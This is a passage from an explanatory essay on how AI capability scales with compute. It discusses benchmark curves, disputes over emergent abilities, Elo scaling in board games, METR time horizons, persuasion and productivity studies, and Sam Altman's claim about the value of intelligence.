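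Accuracy on three benchmarks of everyday physical reasoning and school science rose smoothly with diminishing returns, much as the loss fell. Kim and colleagues chose their training methods by loss alone and did not run the benchmarks until the end, so they could not have tuned the models to the tests.

A separate experiment combined the predictions of several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, each trained further on the same 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The average score on three maths benchmarks was 35.8% with one copy, 38.8% with two, 40.4% with four and 40.6% with eight. Successive doublings of compute therefore added 3.0, 1.6 and 0.2 points. Scores were far below the maximum, so the benchmarks' ceiling did not cause the flattening. The copies had all learned from the same text, and combining more of them added less and less new information.

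These experiments differ from normal scaling, in which developers increase the text along with the network. But they show that language models' scores do not always rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Scores follow that line only if the loss keeps falling by a useful amount with each tenfold increase and the test has enough questions the model is close to answering correctly.

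### Where the line ends

Researchers tend to plot tests on which the line looks straight. Kim and colleagues needed benchmarks that were informative for models of their size, Lourie and colleagues looked for tasks that "show signal at small scales", and Qin and colleagues abandoned accuracy as a metric where scores were close to chance. These choices are sensible, because a test that every model fails or every model passes can't distinguish between them. But as a result, published charts over-represent the middle of the S-curve, and their straight lines are partly a product of how people choose tests.

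When a score nears its ceiling, the test stops measuring progress, even if the models continue to improve. Some tests have a ceiling below 100%, for example because the answer key contains mistakes. Once scores level off near the ceiling, the developer needs a harder test to learn whether ability has levelled off too. In the middle of the range, a straight line shows that each tenfold increase in compute has added the same number of points on that test. It does not show how long this will last, or how much a point matters in practice.

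Scores can also fall as models grow. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) reported examples in a paper on the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. These results are compatible with the scaling laws, because a model's loss can fall while its score on a task gets worse.

On a question with a tempting wrong answer, larger models can do worse before they do better, even as their loss on the right answer falls. Suppose a small model gives the right option 1% of its total probability and the tempting one 0.5%, with the rest going to text that is not among the options. It chooses correctly, but only because it has learned little about either answer. A larger model that gives them 10% and 15% gets the question wrong, and a still larger one that gives them 50% and 20% gets it right again. Across the three models, the loss on the right answer falls from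 4.6 nats to 2.3 and then 0.7. Lourie and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wei, Kim and others that found this U-shaped pattern on real tasks, so extrapolating falling scores to larger models is no safer than extrapolating rising ones.

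## Do new abilities appear suddenly as networks grow?

On some tests, scores stay at the level of guessing while models grow tenfold or a hundredfold, and then a larger model does much better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If they are right, a flat score is weak evidence that the next larger model will also fail. Critics reply that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

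### Where scores left chance level

Most of these cases use few-shot prompting, in which the input contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model answers without further training. The table shows the size at which models first scored well above chance on five tasks.

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
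| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last task, Word in Context, shows that a flat score can be misleading. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing on it, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. But when Google later enlarged PaLM, which processes text in one direction like GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, PaLM's score rose well above chance.

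The size at which an ability appears varies between models, even on the same task. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to beat chance at 13 billion parameters, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion. On 14 of the more than 200 tests in BIG-Bench, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion were close to guessing, but PaLM with only 62 billion was not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM had better training text and a better design, which included splitting numbers into separate digits.

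The benefit of a technique can also be emergent. LaMDA did better on maths problems when asked to write out its reasoning first than when asked for the answer directly, but only at 68 billion parameters or more.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a model family can improve smoothly and still seem to gain abilities suddenly, mainly because the scoring rule distorts the improvement. Too few test questions and too few large models make the distortion worse.

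Exact-match scoring gives a point only if the whole answer is right, so errors compound over the answer as they do over a long task. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, each one token, and the loss per digit halves with every tenfold increase in network size.

| Parameters | Loss per digit | Each digit right | Whole answer right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 4.0 |
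| 10 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 100 billion | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 1.6 |
| 1 trillion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 10 trillion | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of mistakes, shown in the last column, falls steadily from the smallest model onward. A reader who looked only at the fourth column would instead conclude that the ability appears near 100 billion parameters. On a test of 100 sums, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero and the next would get about two right.

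Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the four sizes of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact-match scoring, the models seemed to gain the ability abruptly when the answer had four or five digits. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. The two largest models, at 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, differ in size by a factor of 26, so a steady rise between them would also have looked like a jump.

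For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues relied on published results. Of the 39 scoring rules in BIG-Bench, only four appeared in Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities there, and two of those, exact match and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. On tasks where LaMDA's accuracy jumped, its Brier score improved smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues add that chance could produce some jumps, because BIG-Bench offers so many combinations of task, scoring rule and model family to search. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 rules per task and about 10 model families, there are close to 90,000 combinations, though their paper says about a million.

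They also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits, and accuracy rose smoothly. Then they gave a point only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. For a group of ten, a network that is right 60% of the time scores 0.6%, one that is right 90% of the time scores 35%, and one that is right 99% of the time scores 90%. Under this scoring, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. They got a similar result with networks that reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff jumped.

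These experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, and the GPT-3 results make it likely that one created the famous jumps in arithmetic. Other jumps may have other causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Smoother scoring shows that a model that gets three of five digits right is closer to being able to add than one that gets one right, but neither answer is useful to someone who needs the total. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute therefore depends partly on what a score means for mastery of the task.

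### Tests that stay at chance until the loss is low enough

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer kept falling while the scores stayed near chance. This explained how scores could hide progress, but it gave no way to predict when they would start to rise.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI compared benchmark scores with pretraining loss. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese set of exam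 questions called C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, never did better than guessing on those four.

Du's team then checked whether the scoring rule had caused the flat stretch. On MMLU and C-Eval, they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability a model gave to the right option, and it too improved only after the loss passed the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, did fall earlier, but they argue that this early fall is not a gain in ability. A model that always puts 100% on option A, whatever the question, is right a quarter of the time and has a Brier score of 1.5. One that always puts 25% on each of the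 four options scores 0.75, which is better, although neither model has learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. Du's team therefore counts only scores below 0.75 as real improvement.

They applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer's team had rescored, and calculated that only the largest model beat uniform guessing. This result depends on their assumption that Schaeffer's team had divided each Brier score by the number of options.

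Smoother scoring does not remove the threshold on exam questions. The evidence for a threshold is weaker for maths word problems, because Du and colleagues did not try a smoother measure there and exact-match scoring may have hidden gradual progress. Once the loss falls below the threshold, scores climb gradually rather than jumping. The results contradict the claim that abilities improve predictably from small sizes upwards, but they don't show that a slightly larger model suddenly masters a subject.

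Du's loss figure of 2.2 applies only to the text used in that study and the way it was split into tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 2.2 for a model with 6 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens, but Du's 6-billion-parameter models still scored no better than chance after 250 billion tokens.

### Many abrupt steps under a smooth curve

In the quantization model, a network learns separate skills one by one, starting with the most common. This could explain how loss falls smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly. The earlier table applied the model to network size, and the same reasoning works for training data if we assume that a network must see a skill used some minimum number of times before learning it.

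Suppose there are 100 skills, and a share 0.61/k² of the training examples need the k-th most common one. The most common skill is then needed in 61% of the examples, the second in 15% and the tenth in 0.6%. A network has a loss of 1 nat on examples that need a skill it lacks, and zero on examples that need a skill it has.

| Training examples | Skills learned | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.240 |
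| 10,000 | 7 | 0.081 |
| 100,000 | 24 | 0.025 |
| 1,000,000 | 77 | 0.0078 |
| 10,000,000 | 246 | 0.0025 |

Every tenfold increase in data divides the loss by about three, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.5. But the score on a test of the tenth skill alone goes from chance to perfect after about 16,500 training examples, when the network has trained on its hundredth example of that skill. The average loss falls by only 0.006 at the same step.

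Many tests draw on more than one skill. A test that needs the 2nd, 20th and 200th skills would improve after about 660, 66,000 and 6.6 million examples, so its improvement would look gradual on a logarithmic axis. A test that needs the 100th to 105th skills would improve sharply between 1.6 and 1.8 million examples. Michaud and colleagues use this to explain why some BIG-Bench tasks improve steadily and others improve suddenly at a particular model size. They add that if someone could estimate how often a skill helps predict the training text, it should be possible to forecast when a model will learn it.

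In *Effective Frontiers*, Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) generalise the idea. They picture a boundary moving down a list of patterns ordered from most to least common. The network has learned the patterns above the boundary, and the rarer ones below it make up the excess loss. Requiring 1,000 examples of each pattern instead of 100 delays learning but leaves the exponent unchanged. In their model, network size, data and training time each set a separate boundary, and the one that has moved least determines the loss. A larger network therefore gains no new abilities if data is the limiting factor.

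To test the mechanism, Michaud's team built a dataset of 500 puzzles. In each one, the network receives a string of 100 zeros and ones and must output whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. The frequency of the puzzles followed a power law, with some far more common than others. As the networks grew, they solved more puzzles, roughly from most to least frequent. Performance on each puzzle improved fairly abruptly, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. Because the researchers designed the puzzles as separate skills, the experiment shows only that the mechanism can work.

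The evidence from real language models is less clear. Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at one size, but on most it fell at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many skills at once. They call the assumption that networks learn everything in discrete pieces their riskiest, and acknowledge that a simpler theory might treat all learning as smooth.

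They also tried to count the skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and confidently, and grouped tokens whose loss depended on the model's parameters in similar ways. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. The theory predicts how fast the groups should shrink from the largest to the smallest. Pythia's loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, but its uncertainty of at least 0.2 is too large for a strong test. Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 for excess loss implies a slope of −1.34, which fits the measurement at least as well.

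### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Later studies mostly train small models on artificial tasks, where researchers can watch an ability form. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that useful internal features build up gradually before the model suddenly masters the whole task. In that case, the jump in the score is real, but the buildup that leads to it doesn't show in the model's performance.

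Networks can learn skills in a regular order. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) studied small models that worked out the rules of unfamiliar algebra problems from examples in their input. Their loss went through the same sequence of plateaus and drops in training runs from different random starting points. The models first learned the format of a problem and which answers were possible, then learned to copy a fact they had already seen, then to copy it with its two terms swapped. Subtler strategies, such as ruling out answers, developed later and gradually, and seemed to build on copying. The quantization model leaves out such dependencies because it treats skills as independent, which Michaud and colleagues list among its weaknesses.

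Zhao and colleagues found in 2026 that whether an ability emerges at a given network size varies randomly with the starting point of training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) confirms this on the Pythia models and finds that the training step at which an ability appears is random too. It also shows that altering a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pick out which earlier tokens matter, could bring out an ability early. This randomness complicates any claim that an ability appears at a particular size. If 30% of training runs at one size gain the ability and 90% do at ten times that size, the average rises smoothly, but a developer who trains one model of each size may see a jump or no change.

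Even if an ability appears at a random time, its arrival in a single run may still be predictable. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports predicting when each run of a small model would gain an ability by watching for an internal change known to come before it. Watching the training loss alone ranked the runs almost as accurately, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning. The internal change also came before the ability in three families of open models. In an artificial language where the change was useful for another reason, however, the simplest version of the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could not gain the ability, and only a stricter version avoided this. The method can't warn of unexpected abilities, because researchers must already have named the ability and know its internal precursor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research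 on the inner workings of networks, concludes that tests on partly trained models offer limited assurance about the finished model.

Some thresholds come from the network's design, so changing the scoring rule cannot remove them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Its author presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. The result shows that a hard threshold can exist, but the task is artificial, and a developer could reach the required depth without adding parameters by making the network narrower.

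### What a threshold does to returns

Enlarging GPT-3 up to 175 billion parameters did not improve its performance on Word in Context. The whole improvement came with the tenfold increase in compute from PaLM's middle size to its largest. Returns on a single task can therefore be zero over a wide range of model sizes, then very high. Wei and colleagues warn that they can return to zero if the score levels off before it reaches a useful level.

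Suppose an ability appears at a certain loss, as Du and colleagues propose and as OpenAI's list of abilities by loss level implies. The compute needed to reach that loss then depends on how close it is to the floor. The table uses Hoffmann's constants and starts from Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94.

| Loss at which the ability appears | Compute needed, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|
| 1.90 | about 3× |
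| 1.80 | about 220× |
| 1.75 | about 13,000× |
| 1.68 | out of reach |

The same kind of ability could require three times as much compute or be impossible to reach by scaling. The threshold in the last row is out of reach because Hoffmann's floor is 1.69, and with Epoch's floor of 1.82 the thresholds in the second and third rows would also be out of reach. If a threshold is close to a model's current loss, the next step in scaling is valuable even on a flat part of the curve, but nobody can list the thresholds in advance.

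A particular task may also have no further thresholds. Du and colleagues caution that new ones may not appear at larger sizes, and they say developers should not take their paper as encouragement to scale further. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues from tests of factual knowledge that some abilities may never emerge in autoregressive models of any size. GPT-3's developers had similar doubts about Word in Context before PaLM's result, so a flat score over a limited range of sizes is weak evidence for a permanent ceiling. In 2022, Wei and colleagues counted dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, including some on chess and difficult maths, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models scored no better than chance. They called such tasks prime candidates for future emergence.

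As general-purpose models grow, they gain many abilities at different sizes, so the jumps in individual abilities largely average out. Whether the average shows diminishing returns depends on how many abilities each increase in size adds and how useful they are, and the existence of jumps determines neither.

The advantage of crossing a threshold first may also be short-lived. Wei initially found that training models to follow written instructions improved their performance on new tasks only in models with at least 68 billion parameters, and worsened it in those with 8 billion or fewer. Sanh and colleagues soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

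## Does the answer depend on how ability is measured?

In most of the evidence so far, ability is measured as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, but a percentage point is not a natural unit of ability. We can rank three models from worst to best without a unit, but to say that returns diminish, we also have to say that the step from the first model to the second was larger than the step from the second to the third. That requires a scale whose units mean the same thing everywhere, as degrees on a thermometer do. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no such scale, so claims that it is improving exponentially or hitting a wall partly reflect the choice of measure.

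### One set of results, three curves

Suppose four models attempt the same kind of task, each trained with ten times as much compute as the one before. In the table, the odds are the number of successes per failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Compute | Success rate | Points gained | Odds | Increase in odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1.0 | – | 0 |
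| 10 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 100 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 7 | 20.1 | 12.7 | 3 |

Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by 2.7, so the gains are constant in log-odds and grow in odds. The gains in percentage points shrink because the success rates are on the upper half of an S-curve.

Which column matters depends on what the model is for. An office that processes 100 forms a day gets 23 more of them right with the second model than with the first, another 15 with the third and another 7 with the fourth. If the office instead has an endless supply of forms and one supervisor who can repair ten failures a day, she can oversee 20 forms a day with the first model, 37 with the second, 84 with the third and 211 with the fourth. The last tenfold increase in compute lets her oversee 127 more forms a day, compared with 17 more for the first.

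The choice of unit affects the relative size of the gaps between results, but a flat line stays flat in any unit. Comparisons between two ways of reaching the same result also stay the same. If better training text raises a score by as much as ten times the compute does, that remains true whether we plot the score, its logarithm or (as Ord does with loss) its reciprocal.

### Playing strength in board games

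Games have a scale of ability based on winning, which is something people care about. Under the Elo system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win, and an 800-point lead raises the odds to 100 to 1. Elo is therefore a log-odds scale, and one step in the last column of the table corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The networks learned with AlphaZero, in which a network plays against itself and searches through possible moves. Jones varied the networks' width and depth, the length of training and the board size, from 3×3 to 9×9, and then played saved copies of the networks against one another.

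Between random play and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo, and this slope was the same on every board. A network with ten times its opponent's compute would win about 95% of the time. Jones says that a network with twice the compute wins about two-thirds of the time. He compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two times in three.

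In this contest, returns diminish when measured by the best number drawn but stay steady when measured by win rate. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, the best of 10 draws is 0.91 on average, the best of 100 is 0.990 and the best of 1,000 is 0.999. Yet a player with 1,000 draws beats a player with 100 in ten games out of eleven, the same rate at which a player with 100 beats a player with 10. Jones calls the match with Hex serendipity until someone finds the same pattern in other games.

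The Elo curve stops rising at perfect play, because no player can do better. The compute needed to reach perfect play rose sevenfold each time Jones made the board one row and column larger, or about 118,000-fold from the smallest board (3×3) to the largest (9×9). The same method therefore stops improving almost at once on a 3×3 board but keeps improving over a much wider range of compute on a 9×9 board. A plateau in a game, like one on a benchmark, may show only that the test has become too easy to measure further improvement.

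Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, two games about making lines. They point out that if Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, then playing strength γ is a power law of compute, where player 1 beats player 2 with probability γ₁/(γ₁ + γ₂). The two games gave almost the same exponents, so the table lists only Connect Four beside Hex.

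| Game | What increases tenfold | Exponent for strength | Elo gained | Odds against the smaller player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Training compute | about 1.3 | about 500 | 18 to 1 |
| Connect Four | Training compute | 0.55 | 220 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Connect Four | Network size, with ample training | 0.88 | 350 | 7.6 to 1 |

Doubling compute multiplies strength by about 2.5 in Hex and by 1.5 in Connect Four. Measured by strength, then, returns to compute increase in Hex and diminish in Connect Four. On the Elo scale, every doubling adds a fixed number of points within each game. Neumann and Gros do not know why the exponents differ. The reason may be that they kept the depth of their networks fixed, while Jones made networks both deeper and wider.

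In Connect Four, the trend broke only when the networks came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly. On average, a player 10 points behind its opponent scores about 48.6% of the points. Every network searched 300 steps per move, so the larger ones also used more compute while playing, a large advantage that the size exponent does not include. When Neumann and Gros gave all the networks the same compute per move, Elo rose much more slowly with size, and the largest networks no longer followed the trend.

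The link between loss and ability was weak in these games. Neumann and Gros used the perfect program to label a test set of Connect Four positions with the result and the best moves. The networks' loss at predicting the result changed little with size, first falling and then rising. Their loss at predicting the best moves fell but stayed far from the minimum, even for networks that played almost perfectly. The test positions came from random moves, so they may have been unlike the positions that decide games between good players. Still, judging the returns to size by this loss would have missed most of the improvement.

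In a third game, Oware, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones, even though a larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros attribute this to a training problem, probably related to how the board was encoded for the network.

Elo has two weaknesses as a general unit of ability. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C, which fails in games like rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings also can't be compared across games, because a 100-point gap in Hex need not reflect the same difference in ability as a 100-point gap in chess.

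### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can do, where length is the time a human expert needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR would expect it to succeed half the time. METR (2026) describes this as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and METR notes that models are usually much faster than people when they succeed. Employers already pay for labour by the hour, so the unit is easier to interpret than a test score.

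To find the horizon, METR fits an S-curve to a model's success rate against the logarithm of task length. For a task of length t and a model with horizon H, the curve gives

odds of success = (H/t)^k,

where k is the steepness. This has the same form as the formula for games, with the horizon as the model's playing strength and the task as its opponent.

If k is 1 and the tasks in the first table each take an expert one hour, the four models have horizons of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20 hours. Success on short tasks levels off while each horizon is about 2.7 times the one before, a pattern similar to that in the task lengths Sinha and colleagues calculated. On ten-hour tasks, the same curve gives the first model a 9% chance of success and the last model 67%.

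A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* objects that it is "a bit circular" to assume that the logarithm of task length is the natural scale for competence and then find that competence improves in a straight line. The choice is reasonable if models' success rates fall smoothly along that scale, which researchers can check. But this would support the scale only as a description of which tasks models fail. It would not show that going from one minute to two minutes is as big an improvement as going from one week to two weeks.

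METR's time-horizon scale must eventually exaggerate progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on the method, says that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, which means only that it could finish tasks of any length, not that it would be arbitrarily capable. A finite improvement in ability would then take the horizon from some number of hours to infinity. It is also unclear how widely the scale applies. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* says METR hopes for an "omnibenchmark" for roughly any model on any task, but the published trend comes from software tasks.

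The estimates for the best models are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. It put Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but these two estimates are still too imprecise to show whether progress had sped up.

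METR's best-known chart plots time horizons against release dates, so it combines the effects of larger training runs and better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to isolate the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family had nearly the same training methods. Across about four orders of magnitude in compute, the time horizon grew roughly as compute to the power 0.45.

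At that rate, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. This is a much larger gain than the earlier estimate of about 40% for a tenfold increase, which assumed that a model's error rate falls in proportion to its excess loss. If both figures are right, models' mistakes on these tasks fall much faster than their excess loss does. Still, each added unit of compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before. A two-hour horizon takes 4.6 times the compute of a one-hour horizon, and a four-hour horizon takes 21 times.

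Several things weaken the result. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from ordinary benchmark scores. For Llama, they also ran METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. The curve levelled off for the largest models. One reason they suggest is that all the Llama models trained on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. When they replaced each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, the fit improved, but the curve still bent somewhat. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

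Whitfill and colleagues use the straight line to argue that if compute grows half as fast, horizons will also grow half as fast. Using OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, they estimate that month-long tasks at 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If the bend is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late instead of two. The forecast assumes that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments and that AI systems will not speed it up by doing the research themselves.

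### Changing people's opinions

Persuasion can be measured without a test that has right answers, by asking people their opinions before or after they see a model's argument. For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write short messages on ten American political issues. In an experiment with 25,982 participants, they compared the opinions of people who read the messages with those of people who read nothing.

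A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 points. By this trend, a model with 300 billion parameters would be about 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion, but direct comparisons showed smaller differences. The researchers assumed that Claude 3 Opus, whose true size is unknown, had at least 300 billion parameters, yet it was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

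Hackenburg and colleagues found a likely reason. They scored each message on whether it was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for its assigned side. Larger models did these things more reliably, and once they adjusted for the score, the effect of size was no longer significant. They had not planned this analysis. Since the best models already had perfect scores, they expected a larger model to gain little.

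The ceiling may apply only to single messages. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a later study of 76,977 British adults, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had models discuss 707 political issues with participants. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than single messages from the same model, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. Across all models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.59 points to the opinion shift. Among open models that the researchers had further trained in the same way, it added 1.83 points.

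In both studies, persuasion rises linearly with the logarithm of scale. The 2024 paper calls this "sharply diminishing returns", while the 2025 paper describes "a reliable persuasive return to model scale". The difference is mostly in wording, since the first phrase refers to the gain per added parameter and the second to the gain per tenfold increase in scale.

The later study also compared size with other ways to make a model persuasive, and that comparison doesn't depend on the unit. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were thought to be the same size but had different further training, and the newer was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. By the fitted trend, a model would need more than 100 times the compute to gain as much from scale. The newer GPT-4o also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. Among the companies' own models, the effect of scale was 0.32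 points per tenfold increase, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so it could have been zero or negative. Differences in further training probably hid the effect of scale.

Human performance is not the upper limit either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, and raised over three times as much in donations to Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm. Most of the advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, the experts could match a system limited to human writing speed and length. The experiments did not vary model size, so they do not show how much of the advantage came from scale.

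### Speeding up people's work

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), the Yale economist Ali Merali measured how model scale affects paid work. Merali gave 300 professional translators short texts to translate, with either no AI help or access to one of 13 models trained with different amounts of compute. Translators with any model took about 31% less time than those without one. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3%, raised grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, and increased earnings per minute, including bonuses for good work, by 16.1%.

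The 12.3% is an average saving of about 51 seconds on a task that took nearly seven minutes with a model. If each tenfold increase in compute kept saving 51 seconds, eight more would cut the time to almost nothing, but if each saved 12.3% of the remaining time, the task would still take over a third as long. The models covered only about two orders of magnitude of compute, too few to show which pattern holds. Translators who had been slower without AI gained over four times as much from extra compute as the faster ones, which may also limit how long the trend can last.

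A second trial, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on tasks that took about 26 minutes. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the time by about 6%, so halving it would take more than ten such increases. The estimate is also statistically weak, because an effect this large would appear by chance about 31% of the time even if compute made no difference. The trial found much stronger evidence that using AI at all helped, raising base pay per minute by 81%.

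The trial's results on quality depend on whether the graded work came from a model alone or from a person using one. For tasks that needed only analysis and writing, Merali also graded the models' unaided answers. Those grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7, compared with 3.52 for people without AI. But people who worked with a model scored about 4.35 whether it was small or large. They improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. Rescaling the grades would not change this flat result, so larger models brought no measurable return in the quality of assisted work in this trial.

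That result comes from short tasks, and it may not last as people learn to use better models. Merali's models also had limited access to tools, which probably hurt them on tasks such as making slides or sending charts by email. The gains from AI on those tasks were much smaller and not statistically significant.

Merali extrapolates from these trials to the whole American economy, estimating 6.9% extra productivity over a decade from the first and about 20% from the second. The trials measured the starting point and the recent trend, but the larger figure assumes that AI progress will keep cutting task times by 8% a year for ten years. That 8% includes the effect of better algorithms as well as more compute.

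### Does value rise faster than cost?

In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", which means that equal steps in intelligence take ever larger increases in resources. He argued that value grows fast enough to make up for this, because the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", and concluded that there is no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

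Whether returns diminish depends on how fast value grows with resources. The table compares two possibilities. In one, each tenfold increase in resources triples the value. In the other, the first tenfold increase doubles the value, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on.

| Resources | Intelligence, as log₁₀ of resources | Value if it triples each time | Value if its growth keeps speeding up |
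|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 27 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 81 | 1,024 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 243 | 32,768 |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 729 | 2,097,152 |

In the third column, value grows exponentially with intelligence but falls further and further behind the cost. Only super-exponential growth is certain to overtake the cost eventually, and in this example that takes six tenfold increases. Altman's conclusion also depends on value overtaking cost soon, which the essay does not establish.

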